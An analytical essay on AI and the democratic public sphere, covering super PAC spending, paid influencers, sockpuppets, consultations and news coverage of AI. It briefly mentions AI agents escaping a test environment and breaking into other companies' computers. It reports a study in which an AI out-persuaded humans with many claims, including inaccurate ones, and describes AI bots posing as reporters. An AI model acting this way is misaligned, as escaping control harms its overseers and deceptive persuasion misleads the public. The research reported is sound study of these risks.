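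The share of Congress's AI tweets that used an ethics frame rose from almost none at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. The volume of #AI tweets about bias and privacy was therefore probably not what drew legislators' attention to those issues. Schiff suggests that the people most concerned with ethics were a smaller group of academics and civil society organisations. If they reached Congress through briefings and reports, a count of public tweets would miss that contact.

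### Which public the tweets represent

People who tweet with #AI are close to what Schiff defines as the relevant public, those with a heightened stake or interest in AI. Schiff also notes that Twitter's political users tend to be younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than the population. A security engineer might well have used the hashtag in 2018, but a resident who opposes a data centre would have had little reason to. Schiff's results therefore differ less from those of Barberá and colleagues than Schiff suggests. Barberá and colleagues found that a random sample of users had little influence on lawmakers, but that more attentive users, who resemble the people tweeting with #AI, had rather more.

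The data also end almost three years before ChatGPT was released. In 2019 few voters had used a chatbot, and a member of Congress could ignore AI without political risk. Barberá and colleagues found that legislators followed the general public slightly more in an election year, so they might respond more strongly to AI now that more than half of voters call it important. But organised interests also have far more money at stake than they did then, and might take up more of legislators' attention.

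No repeat of Schiff's test on data from 2023 or later has turned up among recent preprints, though one may exist elsewhere, particularly in research on hearings and bills. The test would be harder to repeat now. In 2019 a researcher could treat Twitter as the main place where politicians, journalists and interested citizens all posted, but many Democrats have since stopped posting there, as Törnberg found, and some users have moved to Bluesky. A new study would have to combine several platforms to avoid mistaking a change in who posts on X for a change in what the public cares about. It would also have to screen out bought signals of public support, which a simple count would treat as coming from citizens.

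### Who writes about AI in Swedish newspapers

*Setting the AI Agenda*, a Swedish study, covers the first year of ChatGPT but addresses an easier question. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Company employees and academics co-wrote the other four. Three readers judged whether each article's main argument concerned a long-term risk, such as human extinction, a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, or no risk at all.

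The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and most of the additional warnings were about short-term risks. Only 11 articles in the whole period dealt with long-term risk. Politicians and computer scientists wrote none of these, while one mathematician wrote four.

Bruinsma and colleagues tentatively conclude that academics rather than politicians lead the Swedish debate. They see this as a change for a country with strong parties, where earlier research had found that voters followed politicians' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. But they counted how many articles each group wrote and did not measure whether either group responded to the other. Politicians might have ignored all 31 academic articles, or might have argued about AI mostly in parliament. To find out who led, the researchers would have to compare when each group made its arguments, and 14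 articles by politicians over two decades are too few for that.

Every writer in the study needed an editor's approval, and the editors mostly chose people with expert credentials or an organisation behind them. This fits Habermas's account of how concerns enter the press. It also means that ordinary citizens, who might have started thousands of discussions online, are almost absent from the place where Swedish politicians could most easily have read their views.

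### Comments on AI rules

The feedback condition requires elites and citizens to respond to each other, so attention alone does not meet it. A legislator who posts about AI in the same week as thousands of other people has shown, at most, that they noticed the subject. Public consultations look more promising, because people are asked for their reasons, which then go to the officials who will decide.

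Under American law, an agency that wants to issue a binding rule must publish a draft, invite comments and consider them before it finishes the rule. An agency that only requests information has no such duty. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered the comments on 40 federal consultations about AI to find out who supplies evidence to regulators. Earlier research had warned that well-resourced groups can gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law.

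That result is evidence against one theory of how industry captures regulators, but it tells us little about ordinary citizens. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and analysed 2,664. They removed 10,452 for being too short to have much substance, about 80% of which were written by individuals, as well as near-identical comments from organised campaigns. These choices are sensible for a study of citations, and officials may well make similar ones. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and the illustrator's single page about her drawings would have neither.

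People who supply evidence to an agency may still have little influence on its rules. Tran and colleagues describe research by Susan Webb Yackee and others showing that agencies respond to comments, but that businesses and other well-resourced groups have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also report Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love believes that agencies often cite comments to defend their rules in court.

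When an agency quotes an objection and explains why it rejects it, the people who objected get an answer, even though the agency may be responding because it could be sued. But these answers go disproportionately to well-resourced groups. People who shared the objection online also get no feedback if they never see the agency's explanation in a long legal document.

Consultations elsewhere have reached few people. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared one consultation in each of three countries. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on openly available models, and Colombia 73 on a plan for adopting AI ethically. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments and 36% of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents came from academia, and only one counted as an individual. None of the governments advertised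 its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno judge that officials were "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop".

Aaronson and Moreno also object that less than 1% of each population took part. This is a strange standard, since 1% of Australians is more than a quarter of a million people, and a few hundred good submissions could contain every argument worth hearing. Which groups are missing matters more than how many people take part. The American consultation concerned a single technical question, and its anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models. It probably reached the issue public that already followed that question, and a parent worried about chatbots would have had no reason to know it existed.

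California came closer to a full exchange in 2025, though mainly with experts. A working group preparing advice on AI policy published a draft in March and invited comments. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter. The final version summarises the criticisms and explains how the group used them, so contributors can check how it handled an argument. But the group had designed its comment form for "a wide range of experts", and those three sectors sent the vast majority of the comments.

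## Paid and fabricated participation

Legislators can't ask everyone what they think about AI, so they look at signals such as petitions, letters and posts. A signal is informative only if people would be unlikely to produce it without holding the opinion. When ten thousand residents write to object to a data centre, many residents probably do object. But if a campaign can get ten thousand letters without widespread opposition, the legislator sees the same letters either way and learns very little from them.

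A campaign can buy advertisements until enough people have clicked, pay people with large followings to repeat its message, or invent supporters and opponents. It can also win an election on one subject and treat the result as a verdict on another.

Paying to spread an opinion is ordinary advocacy. It becomes deceptive when it misleads people about who is speaking, who is paying or how many people agree. For example, a company that signs an advertisement against state AI laws is advocating, but if it secretly pays a popular mother of three to present the same text as her own opinion, it is deceiving her followers, even if every sentence is true.

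### The money on both sides

Most of the known American cases involve two rival networks built around super PACs, political committees that may accept unlimited donations. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and opposes separate state rules. It said that December that it supports candidates who want a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to back candidates who want stricter regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

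Leading the Future has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The figure comes from election filings that Koltai (2026) examined for the investigative outlet Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, wrote the accelerationist manifesto of 2023.

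Public First depends heavily on Anthropic, which pledged $20 million in February 2026, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. By September, the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million himself.

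Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. This restricts Public First less than it seems to, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on other work and other donors' money on candidates. Only about $40 million of the September total came from other donors, yet Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms. It may have raised much more in the autumn, or its count may include issue advertising that it does not class as election spending.

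Super PACs have to name their donors, but each network also has a nonprofit that doesn't have to (Build American AI on one side, Public First Action on the other). The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. The centre, which wants tighter limits on election spending, counts both Anthropic's and Brockman's donations. In its view, both sides drown out people who can't afford to give as much.

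### Half a million names

Build American AI says more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" supporters. Most seem to have come through advertising. The group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on sign-up ads by the beginning of March 2026, according to the Google and Meta data in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. If the ads produced every sign-up, each one cost about a dollar, and one person signed up for every 20 to 24 ad views.

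Transformer accepts that many of the names belong to real people, but what those people wanted is much less clear. Some ads invited them to help America "beat China", and one read "Congress must act now", which a worried parent could easily take as a call for regulation. But the group's website offers supporters a letter to send to legislators, asking them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". A lobbyist might therefore count a parent who wanted regulation as an opponent of it.

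The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had already shown that such a list can be useful in lobbying. It created the Stand With Crypto Alliance, which graded politicians and organised supporters to write to Congress. Few of those supporters became effective organisers, but politicians could no longer dismiss the industry's demands without seeming to dismiss some of their own voters.

Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the list. Carson called it "vaporware", but he runs the rival network, whose labeling is also questionable. Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor at the time was a technology company worth $380 billion.

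A bought list of signers mainly damages the feedback condition, because a legislator who responds to it is responding to a position that many of the signers may never have considered. But Google and Meta publish what political advertisers spend, so a legislator's staff can check how a group built its list before treating it as a sign of public opinion.

### Paid influencers

Build American AI also hired influencers. WIRED's report *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes a campaign that first used lifestyle influencers to promote American innovation, then presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly.

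Other influencers promoted the sale of American chips to China. Philip Dowdell investigated them in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026). He noticed that their posts contained shortened links that went through a tracking address before reaching the promoted article. The tracking address recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell traced it to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose terms promise influencers a fee when a follower clicks or signs up.

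He used this method to identify more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. The campaigns often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on chips. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Most of the posts did not disclose any payment, though one was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

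The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but they rarely show who hired it. Nvidia stood to gain from articles praising chip sales to China, but that does not prove it paid for them. The findings also rest on the work of one investigator, Dowdell, whose outlet belongs to The Midas Project, a campaign group critical of AI companies. He has published his data, so others can check the links.

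Many people get their news from a few personalities they trust, so undisclosed payments to those personalities damage the independence of the media. Someone who follows ten of these accounts may think ten people independently reached the same view on chip exports, when one client paid for all ten posts. Both campaigns used the frame of a race with China, one to warn Americans about Chinese AI and the other to justify selling China the chips to build it.

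### Invented opponents and reporters

A sockpuppet is an account whose operator pretends to be someone else. Lorenz and Johnston link Leading the Future to several sockpuppets that ridiculed its critics in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*. One, called "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It posted generic jokes until October, then switched to posting about AI when Build American AI began campaigning publicly. Its favourite opponent was another account, "Jonathan Doomer", whose persona claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI. Both accounts started posting about AI on the same day.

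If one operator ran both accounts, it wrote both sides of the argument and could make the critic look as foolish as it liked. The timing is suggestive, but it can't establish on its own who ran them.

In a May press release, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) made the more serious allegation that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site run by Republican lobbyists, where AI bots posed as reporters to collect damaging material on the industry's critics. The Tech Oversight Project is one of those critics, and it credits the discovery to The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, co-wrote the sockpuppet investigation. Much of the evidence on the fake site, the sockpuppets and the Urban Legend campaigns therefore comes from one organisation with a stake in the dispute. This is no reason to reject the findings, but they need independent confirmation.

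Sockpuppets damage inclusion because a caricature takes the place of people who hold the view. A reader who knows the case against fast AI development only through Jonathan Doomer hasn't heard the real arguments. Sockpuppets also damage feedback, since anyone who replies in earnest is arguing with an operator who can't be persuaded. A fake news site directly violates media independence, and it may make people wary of talking to real reporters. None of the investigators says how much these methods cost, but opening an account is free and AI can now do most of the writing.

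### Election advertisements that never mention AI

The networks spent far more on elections than on any of this. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 midterms and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First Action likewise varied their message about Trump to suit the voters they were addressing.

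The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Leading the Future planned to copy the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 approach and talk about whatever mattered to voters. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Advertisements attacked him over immigration because he had once worked for Palantir, a contractor for the immigration enforcement agency. Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of the company's immigration work.

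These advertisements were not fabricated participation, because the group had announced its aims and its first target. Bores told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that he appreciated its being "so direct". But a voter who saw only the advertisement would not have known that the election had anything to do with AI. That weakens feedback, because a vote cast over immigration doesn't show what the voter thinks about AI audits.

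The advertisements may also weaken the fourth condition, that decision-makers respond to the public. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared" of facing the kind of spending crypto companies had used. A legislator who drops a bill for that reason is unlikely to say so. Economic power would then influence legislation without the public argument Habermas wanted it to go through.

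### How the candidates fared

*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, gives the results as they stood shortly after the November elections, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
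| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate largely because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The candidates it backed in riskier races mostly lost. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that committees in or close to the network spent that amount on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, lost despite more than $500,000 in support each.

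Bores lost his primary in June, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. Many people still attributed his loss to Leading the Future's spending. After OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

It is unclear what either network gained from its spending. McAdams won and promptly called for "federal guardrails" on AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. Public First's winners are more predictable, because they include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California. Carson called the elections "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman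 for Leading the Future, replied that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that threshold does mean that blocking a federal law takes far fewer allies than passing one.

### What AI does to the cost of persuasion

Campaigns like these pay people to write, talk and knock on doors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, to test whether AI could do such work better. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

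In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. They were not told which it was. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings compared with the control group.

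| Persuader | Basic hourly pay | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | £12 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement afterwards was too small to rule out chance.

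The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all groups persuasion rose with the number of claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. Opinions changed this way are not the result of deliberation, because nobody can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

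In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues give figures that allow a rough cost comparison, though they did not calculate the cost of a campaign. A canvasser paid £140 an hour would earn about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, so a thousand conversations would cost about £33,000, even with no waiting between them. An AI would write fewer than 2,000 words in each, which costs pennies at commercial rates. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, so the listener's time costs far more than the AI's half of the conversation. Few people outside a study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. Cheap persuasion makes access to an audience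 more valuable, so campaigns will still have reason to pay for contact lists and influencers.

The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. For lasting change, a campaign would probably have to keep talking to the same people, and no one has yet tested whether repetition works.

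An AI that argues openly on behalf of a named group is a new form of ordinary advocacy, and it might help a small charity or residents' group compete with richer opponents. The same AI behind a sockpuppet is more dangerous than a meme account because it can hold a long, well-informed conversation with anyone who doubts it. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models argue for. In a debate about regulating those companies, that would seriously breach media independence.

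### The arguments officials repeat

A company doesn't need invented supporters if officials already repeat its arguments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency consistently adopts the policies favoured by the companies it is supposed to regulate. These mechanisms include lobbying, funding research, playing down risks and officials' adoption of the industry's framing. The researchers found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

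Forty-nine of the articles also contained a narrative justifying the industry's influence. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest were also frequent. Build American AI's sign-up ads used the narratives about innovation and the national interest, promising to keep innovation at home and beat China.

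The counts depend heavily on how Birhane and colleagues chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they took from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, but in only 3% of the 75 they found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The labels were difficult to apply. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had no mechanism in common until they discussed their differences. The researchers describe their work as interpretive and do not claim to measure how much capture there is.

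Treating "regulation stifles innovation" as a sign of capture is also a problem, because the claim may be true of a particular rule. A minister who accepts the argument after weighing it against the objections has deliberated, but one who merely repeats it has not answered the objectors, which violates the fourth condition. A news report that quotes the minister's conclusion will often look the same in both cases.

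Inclusion is easier to check, because anyone can count whom reporters quote. Birhane and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that 67% of the quotations about AI in the *New York Times* came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society groups. The newspaper tended to present the company representatives as experts and the civil society groups as sceptics.

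## The quality press as a common point of reference

Habermas expects the quality press to put the same few issues before everyone and to report on them by its own standards. It can do this for AI only if people still read newspapers, or at least hear what is in them, and if newspapers don't depend on the companies they write about. Even a popular and independent newspaper wouldn't be a common point of reference if the people arguing about AI were all discussing issues other than the ones it covered.

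### Who still reads it

The *Digital News Report* is a yearly online survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. The 2026 edition found that, for the first time, more people got news from social media and video networks than from either television or publishers' own websites and apps, on average across 48 markets. The institute's *Impartiality and personality are not opposites* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in the United States used social media for news, compared with 45% each for television and news websites.

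Someone who opens a *New York Times* article on Facebook has used social media for news, so these figures don't show that people have stopped reading what newspapers publish. But that reader sees less of the rest of the paper. The institute calls the new relationship with news "more incidental", since people come across it while looking at other things. One defence of Habermas's footnote was that readers of a general newspaper come across subjects they weren't looking for. A feed can also do this, but it picks each item separately for each user. The parent might see an article about chatbots but never see the one about copyright that appeared beside it in print.

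The Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust the news in general fell five points to 25% in 2026, the lowest since the survey began tracking trust in 2015 and well below the 37% average across all markets. Individual newspapers do better. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* each scored 43%, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026).

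The institute asks people who have heard of a brand to rate its news from 0 to 10, and counts a rating of 6 or more as trust. The average can hide a deep split. For example, a newspaper known to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would score 43% if 76% of the Democrats and 10% of the Republicans trusted it. Such a newspaper could be a focal point for Democrats, but Republicans would treat its reports as the enemy's, which is the closing-off that Habermas feared in 2022.

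The most trusted American news brands are local television stations and local or regional newspapers. This helps the resident, whose local paper covers the planning board, more than the engineer, because few local newsrooms can afford a reporter who understands how an AI agent gets out of a test environment.

Only 16% of Americans pay for online news, four points fewer than a year earlier. The size of the fall is uncertain because the institute's original survey gave 13% and it used a repeat poll instead. Many of the best reports on AI are behind paywalls, and most people learn about them from someone else's summary. The share of Americans who sometimes or often avoid the news rose three points to 45%. They may still hear about AI from colleagues or their children, but an editor's choice of front page has little direct influence on them.

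Some of the summaries come from creators, people who build a following under their own name on YouTube, TikTok or a podcast. In the 2025 *Digital News Report*, 22% of Americans said they had come across news or commentary from the podcaster Joe Rogan in the previous week. Creators like him can reach people who would never open a newspaper, and some discuss a newspaper's findings at length. But no editor has to approve their stories, and their followers can't easily see who pays them, as the undisclosed campaigns about chip exports showed. Newspapers have started to copy creators' style. At the American launch of the 2026 report, one panellist urged newsrooms to try new ways of connecting with audiences.

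### News from a chatbot

AI chatbots still account for a small part of the shift away from publishers' own sites, but the report's lead author told Aspen Digital (2026) that the direction is clear. In the 2025 edition, 7% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25.

A chatbot makes a poor focal point in one respect, because it writes a new answer for each user. Two people who read the same article can argue about a sentence in it, but if the illustrator and the engineer each ask a chatbot what happened in AI this week, they may get different events and different claims about the same event. Neither can look up what the other was told. However, the study of AI search during the 2024 election season found that AI search led people to read more of the news topics everyone else was reading. A chatbot could therefore bring people back to the same topics without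 giving them a common text.

Accuracy is another concern. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The developers have since replaced the models behind those answers, so the rate may now be lower.

Better models would not solve the problem of independence. When someone asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI handled a security incident well, OpenAI controls the system that selects and summarises the reporting. This is a problem even if OpenAI does not slant the answers, just as a newspaper owned by OpenAI would fail the first of the four conditions even if its articles were fair.

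### From product news to criticism

The best evidence in 2018 suggested that British newspapers covered AI largely on the industry's terms. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles from six British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* and found that nearly 60% centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. When a product launch prompts an article, the company has chosen the article's subject and timing, even if the coverage is critical.

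Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about three American newspapers. They studied all 208 articles mainly about AI that the newspapers published from July 2021 to June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded whether each article stressed AI's benefits or its costs, whom it quoted, and whether it used the language of hype (words such as "revolutionary") or of disappointment. The remaining articles in each row below gave both sides equal weight or mentioned neither.

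| Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* (48) | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| *New York Times* (60) | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| *Wall Street Journal* (100) | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the AI product discussed (52) | 21.2% | 71.2% |
| Quoting such people and others (115) | 32.2% | 46.1% |
| Quoting only others, or nobody (41) | 70.7% | 12.2% |

Vicsek and colleagues call the coverage cautious, meaning that grand predictions were rare. Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present, more of them expressed disappointment than hype, and the most common complaint was that AI didn't work well enough. Across the whole sample, benefits still prevailed in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, but much of this lead comes from the *Journal*, which supplied almost half of the articles. If each newspaper counts equally, the lead narrows to 42% against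 40%.

The lower half of the table relates more to independence. Benefits prevailed in 71% of articles when journalists quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% when they quoted no such people. This doesn't prove that the sources made the articles positive, because a journalist who has already decided to write about a failure will look for critics. University researchers describing their own systems also counted as having a stake, so the pattern isn't only about companies. But journalists who are short of time will often write an article that needs only one source, usually the developer.

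Some journalists raised criticisms themselves. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% in the *Times* still stressed the costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*. Only 52 articles in the whole sample quoted interested parties alone, so these percentages are based on small numbers.

People from business appeared in 155 of the 208 articles and activists in eight. All but one of those eight articles stressed AI's drawbacks. Politicians and government officials appeared in 35 articles, which also tended to include criticism. Readers of these newspapers would have seen plenty of doubts about AI, but mostly from journalists, officials and former employees, and hardly ever from groups organised by the people affected.

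### Why the studies disagree

The Reuters Institute has also published a much harsher judgement, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. It cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and others of 30 studies, which found that most of the research reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". This conflicts less with the cautious tone than it seems to, because Vicsek and colleagues also found more benefits than costs. Their study differs mainly in asking about exaggeration, and an article can be favourable without exaggerating.

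The study of 2021–22 coverage is also too old to show how newspapers cover AI agents that break into other companies' computers. The three American newspapers published fewer AI articles in those years than at the previous peak in 2019, and far fewer than after the launch of ChatGPT. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and "superintelligence" hardly came up. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* found that established American media had moved past early optimism, and it lists fears about disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms, environmental costs and threats to human existence.

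Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, studied coverage of generative AI in the *Times* and the *Journal*. The two newspapers wrote most often about social and economic effects, and they placed responsibility for ethical problems and their solutions more often with society than with individuals. This helps public deliberation because it gives legislators something to decide. An article about a chatbot and a lonely teenager doesn't do that if its advice is for parents to supervise their children better.

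*Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen, compares AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. Journalists in all three countries treated AI's impact as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain, a view the paper calls "open-ended technological inevitability". A count of positive and negative articles would miss this shared assumption. The journalists often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

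If an article that followed this pattern listed ten dangers, Vicsek's coders would mark it as critical. Magalhães would still say it served the interests of big technology companies, because readers would debate how to adapt to AI but never whether to have it. Magalhães thinks journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

That is a fair complaint about inclusion but weaker evidence of dependence on the industry, since a journalist might independently conclude that no country is going to stop AI. The comparison also ended in September 2023. Since then, heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown, and newspapers have had to report those calls.

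On this evidence, the AI industry has more influence over whom the large newspapers quote and when they write than over what they conclude, and the papers do not simply repeat AI companies' views.

### The same risk in different newspapers

A common point of reference requires separate groups to discuss the same claims, so it matters whether outlets report the same dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied this in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They gathered links to 178,172 AI-related articles from January 2022 to October 2024, but could retrieve the text of only 31,252. The others had disappeared or were behind a paywall or a sign-up page. Their sample therefore covers what people can read for free and leaves out much of the quality press.

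OpenAI's model GPT-4o then picked out 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted each harm into one of seven categories. Allaham and colleagues checked the sorting against 300 harms they had labeled by hand. The model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no harm was wrongly included in a category or left out of it.

Coverage priorities differed by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 37.3% of the American ones, but in only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Australian and British outlets covered deliberate misuse more than the others did, and American outlets covered it least. Allaham and colleagues suggest that Israeli and South African outlets covered discrimination more than others because of the conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid. These differences are modest, and no country's outlets ignored a category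 that another country's outlets considered important.

The category that includes relying too much on AI and using it unsafely was the least common everywhere. It appeared in 9.3% of all the articles, although GPT-4o was also least reliable at recognising it. The parent's worry about what a chatbot might tell a fourteen-year-old falls into this category, so up to late 2024 the parent had less to read in the free press about that worry than almost anyone else had about theirs.

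Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table gives the share of each side's articles that covered each risk, and an article could cover more than one.

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
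| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the two groups used the word "bias" to mean harm to different people. In the articles behind the figure, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might be skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition wrongly flagged her as a suspect in a carjacking.

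Safety coverage was divided too. Left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and systems that don't work, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could wipe out humanity. This fits the contrast between Bluesky users who mocked warnings about superintelligence and Truth Social users who took some of them seriously. Each audience may have been repeating what its media reported, or the media may have been writing for an audience that already held those views.

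The outer groups should not carry too much weight. More than half of the 7,893 American articles came from outlets rated left of centre but not "left", and fewer than 500 came from the right-leaning group, so a few busy websites could have shaped its results. Outlets rated right of centre covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2%. The moderate press on both sides covered much the same concerns.

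### Deals, lawsuits and owners

Newspapers now do business with the companies they cover. AI developers need large amounts of reliable text to train models and answer questions about current events, and publishers want to be paid for supplying it. In May 2024, News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to license its articles to OpenAI. The *Journal* valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years. News Corp has since signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year (Pew Research Center, *The Briefing*, 2026). The *Washington Post* reached an agreement with OpenAI in April 2025.

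Other publishers have sued AI companies, and several have both sued and signed licensing deals. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025. News Corp is suing the AI search company Perplexity for copyright infringement, and Perplexity claims that News Corp tried to "entrap" its chatbot to produce evidence.

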